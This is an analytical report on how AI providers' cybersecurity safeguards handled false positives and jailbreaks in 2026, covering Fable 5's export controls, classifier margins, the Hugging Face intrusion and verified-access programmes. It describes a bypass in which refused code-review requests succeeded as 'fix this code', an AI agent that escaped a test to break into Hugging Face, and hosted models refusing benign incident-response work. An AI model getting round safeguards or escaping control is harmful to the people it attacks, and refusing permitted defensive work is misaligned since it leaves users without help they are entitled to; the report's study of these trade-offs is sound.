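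*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation for using an invisible safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until one version passes, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests of this kind now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers receive a reason.

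The argument for secrecy has some force, because a narrower safeguard interrupts fewer people, but each hidden false positive does more harm. A programmer who gets a deliberately weakened answer may blame the instructions or spend hours looking for a fault in working code, and has no reason to try another model. The claim of very few false positives is also hard to check from outside, because the people affected don't know they have anything to complain about.

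Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

### "Fix this code"

On Friday 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

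The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and helped establish the practice of paying outsiders to report flaws. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

Moussouris described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

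Anthropic says the model identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts are compatible, because a script that checks a patch often has to attempt the attack. When Anthropic tried other models, it found that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8 could also find these flaws. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

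Both accounts come from sources that wanted the model to be available again. Anthropic sells it, and Moussouris had signed an open letter against the controls. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to lift the controls, according to Techzine, although most had not seen the report.

Moussouris argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. The prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and defenders need a model that can find a bug, fix it and test the fix. Kahn (2026) reported that she considered the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

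She is right that a model can't repair a flaw it can't find, so a provider that blocks all vulnerability finding will also block a lot of repair work. But an attacker can also ask for a repair, and the corrected code shows where the flaw was. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a patch. How much this matters depends on whether the model finds flaws that other tools miss, which it apparently did not do in the Amazon report.

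The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique.

### Anthropic's case for the margin

Anthropic's main argument for a wide safety margin is that many jailbreaks are narrow and gain an attacker little. Suppose requests are scored from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly harmful), and those above 60 could do real damage. If the classifier starts blocking at 60, a trick that makes a request look ten points safer can let through a request with a true score of 69. If it starts blocking at 40, the same trick lets through requests only up to 49, which are still harmless. Anthropic says the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor in this way.

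The wider margin also blocks honest users' requests that score between 40 and 60, and a trick that lowers scores by 30 points would still get a request scoring 69 past it. Anthropic's worst case is a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and it had found none by 30 June. It also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

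After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable's security classifiers to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access |
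| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

The prohibited category covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of it, such as techniques for evading detection. Most of the deliberate overblocking affects low-risk dual-use requests. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of these, but blocking them makes it less likely that a high-risk request gets through.

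The work described in the launch complaints closely fits the benign category. Suiche had asked for secure code, Lee had done incident response, and Palmiotti's blog post would probably count as news or education, which Anthropic also lists as benign. By Anthropic's definitions, these blocks were false positives, and stricter rules for penetration testing do not explain them.

### Comparison with hurried antivirus signatures

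Like McAfee's signature in 2010 and Microsoft's after the DigiCert breach, the June classifier responded to a single event. The threat may also have been small, as it was in McAfee's case, where the target was a relatively minor virus. Anthropic's tests suggested that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

Anthropic had more time than McAfee, though, and worked on the problem for about two weeks. It knew before release that the classifier would flag more harmless requests and said so publicly, while McAfee learned about its mistake from customers. When Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged a request, Opus 4.8 usually answered it, whereas McAfee's error left computers unable to start.

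Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the known technique over 99% of the time, but said only that false positives happen "more often", which could mean a tenth more or three times as many. An antivirus laboratory would not accept a detection rate without a false positive rate. The 99% figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier handles requests worded differently for the same purpose.

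The new classifier is hard to justify under the cost rule on security grounds alone, because a miss would have given an attacker almost no extra help, according to Anthropic. But Fable 5 had been unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks. If the government would not have lifted the controls without a fix, some extra false positives were worth accepting to get the model back. Anthropic developed the classifier in close cooperation with officials, but it doesn't say that the government set this condition.

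### How Anthropic reduced the blocks

Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards first. The classifier works from written rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported in August that this had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

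Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separating harmless requests from harmful ones, and how much from blocking less of everything. The rewriting and retraining suggest that at least part of it came from better separation.

Two later versions of the model came with changes to the security classifiers. Anthropic announced the first on 1 September in *Made with Fable 5.1*, and Pogorelec (2026) reported the second on 10 November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

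| Announced in 2026 | Area | Reported change | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | Biology | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| September | Cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| November | Cybersecurity | About 60% fewer blocks | Fable 5.1 |
| November | Biology | About 40% fewer blocks | Fable 5.1 |

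Combined, the two cybersecurity figures would mean that Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as much as Fable 5 did. This is a rough estimate because the September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November figure covers several products. The starting point was also probably higher than at launch, since the classifier from the end of June had added false positives.

Part of the September reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic describes the result as 60% fewer false positives in one place and 60% fewer interventions in another, which are different measures. If Anthropic decided in September to allow a request that the classifier was supposed to block in August, the classifier hasn't become more accurate, though the effect is the same for a programmer who wants to check code for flaws.

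The new policy also allowed most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to obtain. Fable's ability to find vulnerabilities had led to export controls in June, and Anthropic offered it as a feature less than three months later. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models.

Anthropic has described its 85% figure for biology in two different ways. In August, it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, it said that the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower September description is right, a researcher who regularly asks about viruses may have noticed no difference.

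Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. For Fable 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from the security company Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards miss misuse, and less severe jailbreaks could have become more common.

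Commercial pressure probably helped. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Customers who can leave give a provider a reason to fix false positives, much as complaints from software publishers do for an antivirus company.

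A provider can also block less if it can find misuse afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each reply, Claude follows a short instruction to assess the conversation, stating whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a human should review it. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

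That rate would be far too high for blocking, but a flag here doesn't interrupt the user, and reviewers can start with the highest-priority cases. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. Their 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed. The method also comes too late to prevent the first harmful reply.

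Reviewing mistakes requires access to the conversations, which many businesses want to keep private. At launch, Anthropic required 30 days' storage of all Fable traffic, partly to find and reduce false positives. Under the system it announced in September, business customers can keep the data on their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. That protects confidential code, but it may leave Anthropic with fewer examples of its classifiers' errors.

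### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The attacker turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models, including one not yet released, that had escaped from a test (Fortune, 2026).

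The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened, which meant giving them a large volume of real attack commands and exploit code. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. It helped them finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

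Later in July, Hugging Face named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused. According to Fortune, they "refused a large part of that work". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the safeguards as treating taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

Anthropic's list, published earlier that month, puts log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering in the benign category, so the blocks look like errors by Anthropic's own standard. A classifier that scans the whole conversation would have processed thousands of genuine attack commands, which would explain the blocks. The June update may have made the problem worse, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

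Falling back to Opus reduces the harm of a false positive only if Opus answers, and in this case it refused too. Malware authors have also tried to make AI analysis tools refuse to examine their code.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing what it had learned with the providers. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

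The account is first-hand and unusually specific, and the company's later report identified the models, but this is only one incident. Hugging Face did not publish the blocked requests or say how long the refusals delayed its work. It could also switch models far more easily than most companies because running open-weight models is its business, whereas a hospital with two security staff might have had to read the log by hand.

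### The argument from Cisco Talos

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Cisco's security research group, Talos, drew a stronger conclusion from the incident. The title refers to the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block their work. Attackers avoid this delay, according to Bianco, because they can choose an open-weight model with few restrictions or strip the safety training out of one. State-backed groups that lost access to the leading hosted models moved to models they ran themselves.

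Bianco thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting because hosted models were much better than the alternatives. Since then, open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and the newest hosted models have tighter restrictions. He advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and either keep a replacement ready or use a model that won't refuse. He calls this "operational sovereignty", meaning that the defender decides what the AI may do.

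The advice to measure refusals is good, partly because it would replace anecdotes with data. Bianco gives no refusal rates of his own. The Hugging Face incident also supports him less than it first appears to, because the attacking models lacked safeguards only because OpenAI had removed them for a test. The case therefore doesn't show that criminals do better with open-weight models. Bianco writes that changing models delayed the response but doesn't say by how much.

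Safeguards probably also put attackers at some disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations. Attackers who use a hosted model risk discovery, so the model presumably offers them something they can't easily get elsewhere. If safeguards push them to a model that is several months behind, they are worse off, though the disadvantage will shrink if open-weight models keep catching up.

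Moussouris argued in July that Chinese developers were advancing partly by training on the outputs of American models, and that cutting off Fable and Mythos under the export controls inconvenienced them without slowing them down. She also thought defenders were still losing time after Fable's return.

No AI company appears to have replied to Bianco directly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 a week after his article, but the main change it announced for security work was permission to look for vulnerabilities, which would not obviously have helped Hugging Face read its logs. Block rates have fallen since then, and that might have helped. Hugging Face could test this by giving Fable 5.2 the same logs and counting the refusals.

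## Access programmes and appeals: how AI companies exempt verified defenders

Hugging Face got around its blocked requests by switching to a model it could run itself. OpenAI and Anthropic offer defenders another option, called verified access. They check a user's identity and work, then loosen the screening for that user.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the aim was to make the safeguards less of an obstacle to legitimate security work. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, and a few organisations got more permissive models.

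OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) announced an expansion of the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

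The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. According to OpenAI, this is what each tier changed at the end of November:

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
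| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
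| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue therefore has no effect on the newest general models. A verified malware analyst who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model, although OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra. Even on supported models, the setting is off by default.

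OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red. Blue removed the separate classifiers, but the model still refused because of its own training. OpenAI wrote the test, which doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the ordinary defensive work it is meant for.

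OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to check that a fix worked. GPT-5.5 refused under its standard safeguards. With trusted access, the lower tier, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also wrote a program to run it against a live website.

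Individuals who apply must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Organisations describe their security work and apply through an administrator. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals can't apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception. Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. It accepts requests to the model only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

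Users in both tiers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. In Red, compliance with these rules depends largely on the user's honesty and OpenAI's monitoring. In OpenAI's August demonstration, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to provide a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. A penetration tester might need such a tool, but a thief could use it in the same way.

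OpenAI does not appear to have published how many applicants it has approved or how long they wait. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations responsible for important software access to Claude Mythos Preview. It named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found over ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. In June Anthropic announced about 150 more members, which would bring the total to around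 200, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). This is a reasonable way to choose if only a few organisations can have a model. It leaves out a hospital with two security staff, although the hospital benefits if members fix the software it runs.

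The Cyber Verification Program is open to anyone on a paid plan. It originally had one level of access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* invited people whose legitimate work had been blocked to apply for an adjustment. Since October Anthropic has offered three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
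| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable. A defender whose work Fable blocks can therefore get verified and switch to Mythos. Anthropic warns that the classifiers will still sometimes block permitted work.

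An individual applying for Defense Access shows government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires much more. A company's own testing team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs proof of an established security programme, such as a paid bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Without either, it must have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and provide a client reference or similar evidence. Anthropic and the US government together review every new application for Specialized Access, but Anthropic moves existing Glasswing members into that tier without a new approval for current models.

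Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and the mass destruction of data or devices. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose. Security firms need separate approval to use the programme for client work.

Anthropic has not published admission numbers for the programme either. It says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved about three hours after Claude blocked them. This single case predates the present tiers by several months, and the newsletter thought that public work linked to a known organisation had helped.

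### Comparison with code signing and reputation

Like an access programme, a code-signing certificate relies on checking an applicant once so that software can treat their later work with less suspicion. An independent authority usually issues the certificate, and every Windows computer can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic check applicants themselves, so a penetration testing firm that Anthropic has approved must apply separately to OpenAI. Software makers likewise have to dispute a detection with each antivirus vendor separately. However, Anthropic does accept evidence from outside bodies such as CREST, which accredits testing firms.

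A certificate authority confirms a publisher's name, but OpenAI and Anthropic also ask what security work the applicant does.

Withdrawing a user's exemption from an AI company's safeguards causes less disruption than revoking a software publisher's certificate. If Windows stops trusting a certificate, programs the publisher signed years earlier may stop working. An AI company can restore the standard safeguards on its own servers, and the user keeps the ordinary model. But it can't take back an exploit the user has already copied, just as revoking a certificate doesn't remove malware from an infected computer.

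Honest users can also lose access. OpenAI revoked access for some individual Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to approve them. At Anthropic, an organisation that exceeds its seat limit in the developer console loses access in every workspace until it removes enough people.

A stolen Blue account would be less useful to an attacker than Bit9's signing certificate was, because the model refuses most advanced requests and OpenAI monitors the account. But the account could still help an attacker write an exploit like the one for React. A stolen Red account would be far more dangerous, which is a good reason for the stricter login rules in the higher tiers. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to use phishing-resistant logins, turn off long-lived access keys and run background checks on staff.

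These measures do little to stop an approved user from renting out the account or submitting requests on someone else's behalf. Both companies forbid this, but they have to detect it from the requests themselves. Partly for that reason, Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it store their data.

Code signing is easier for newcomers than these access programmes. A new publisher can buy a certificate, and SmartScreen lets people run its program after a warning while the program builds a reputation. Neither AI company says that a long record of harmless requests would earn a user a higher tier. A penetration testing firm in its first months may fail Anthropic's requirements, however skilled its staff, unless it has an accreditation or has been credited with finding a vulnerability.

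Independent researchers can get Blue or Defense Access but not the tiers meant for developing exploits. Neither programme has a separate route for students, but an adult student can apply as an individual, and a university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation. Someone under 18 who is learning security can't get Blue.

### Who decides who is a defender

The best argument for verification is that nobody can prove authorisation in a prompt. Without identity checks, a company that gets the same request from a penetration tester and a stranger has to help both or block both. Verification also makes attackers risk exposing their real identity, or spend time and money obtaining a false one.

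The argument assumes that verified users misuse the models much less than others do. This is probably true, since most criminals would avoid showing a passport and letting the company store their requests. But neither company appears to have published a misuse rate for verified users, so outsiders can't tell how much looser the screening could safely be.

The main objection to access programmes is that they let AI companies decide who may use the best tools for defence. OpenAI wrote in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria and automated checks, and later argued against limiting these abilities to a few selected organisations.

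OpenAI still makes the decision. An identity check is fairly objective, but an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" is a matter of judgement. If OpenAI rejects an applicant, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. The company also sells security products, so it may have to judge applications from competitors.

Anthropic is more open about its reasons for refusing an organisation. It considers the country's legal environment and whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These risks are real, but they have little to do with whether the applicant is a professional defender. A foreign electricity company's application for Specialized Access also depends on a review involving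 the US government, which may have its own political interests.

Opening the strongest models to everyone would give attackers the same help as defenders, though it would avoid these judgements. A fairer system would keep the identity checks and add published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic comes closest to this with its detailed list of evidence. It also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but neither company describes an outside appeal.

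### What happens after a wrong flag at OpenAI

Suppose a developer asks ChatGPT to reproduce a known flaw in their own website, and the classifier wrongly flags the request. The notice in OpenAI's May example read: "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk." It suggested rephrasing the request if the flag seemed wrong and linked to the trusted access programme.

The developer may solve the problem in a minute by rephrasing the request, but OpenAI won't learn from this that the classifier made a mistake. Attackers also reword blocked requests, so several attempts in a row could look suspicious.

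OpenAI may instead send the request to a fallback model and tell the user. In Codex, its programming tool, users can report a mistake with the /feedback command. A program that uses OpenAI's API may get the error code "cyber_policy", sometimes after part of the reply has arrived.

Enough flags can also lead to a seven-day suspension, which the customer can appeal through support. If an organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI says it issues warnings and has a person review the case before suspending an individual user.

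OpenAI asks approved Daybreak users who report a wrong block to include the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description with confidential details removed. It tells them to leave out private keys, exploit targets and other companies' confidential data. The instructions don't include a response time.

Losing the whole account is more serious. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the user tanwe claims to recruit security staff and to have pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT, some of the text mentioning penetration testing and exploit development. According to the post, OpenAI deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with a standard message that ruled out further appeals. Someone signing as "Smith" then replied, moved the case to a private support ticket and closed the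 thread.

Nobody outside OpenAI can verify tanwe's story, and the outcome isn't public. tanwe also mentions a wave of similar deactivations, but forum posts aren't enough to tell how common these are, and some complaints may come from people who lost their accounts for good reason.

### Missed misuse has a better reporting channel

A security researcher who gets past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards can report the method through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic had previously offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, as described in its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

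No AI company appears to have an equally open programme for false positives. Anthropic accepts comments on its cybersecurity safeguards by e-mail, and OpenAI has its feedback command and support staff. Neither seems to publish how many false positives users report, how many of those reports it confirms or how long it takes to respond. Anthropic's target waiting times are for applications to its verification programme, and its figures on the reduction in blocks don't include the outcomes of individual complaints.

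Anthropic's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks by what they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack would still take and how easily attackers could learn the method. The company has no comparable public scale for false positives, though AMTSO proposed one for antivirus products ten years ago.

One jailbreak could enable a serious attack, so it makes sense to encourage skilled people to find it first. But the companies also have a financial reason to concentrate on misses. The Amazon jailbreak took Fable off the market for weeks, whereas a false block mostly harms the user.

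The companies often respond to a false positive by inviting the user to get verified. That can help one analyst quickly, as in the AppSec Santa case, but it doesn't correct the classifier for anyone else. It also risks making verification necessary for work that shouldn't need it. Anthropic's July list for Fable 5 classed incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign. By October, Anthropic was offering Defense Access for incident response and malware analysis. The two policies cover different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a small company could reasonably ask why it needs approval to investigate its own break-in.

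### Why a blocked prompt is hard to share

A software maker has usually already released the program that an antivirus product flags, so sending the file to the vendor reveals nothing new. A blocked AI conversation, however, may contain unreleased code, passwords or details of an unfixed flaw, and the user may not have the right to share this material. Hugging Face's attack log, for instance, contained stolen credentials.

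Removing confidential details from an appeal can make a mistaken block impossible to reproduce, because the classifier evaluates the request together with everything else in the model's context. If a few lines of code in a long project caused the block, a redacted summary may leave them out. The company can look up the original conversation if it stored it, but some customers pay to have nothing stored, which makes it harder for them to prove an error.

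Publishing blocked prompts would also help attackers. If a company listed a harmless request that its classifier had blocked alongside a similar one that passed, an attacker could see which change of wording made the difference and try it on a harmful request. A list of corrected mistakes would also show attackers wording that the new classifier lets through. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak already public gets the maximum score for how easily attackers can learn it.

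A company could avoid both problems by keeping the prompts private and publishing only summary figures. For example, it could state each quarter how many false positives users reported, how many it confirmed and the median time to correct them. VirusTotal did something similar when it announced how many false positives its 2015 trial had helped to fix.
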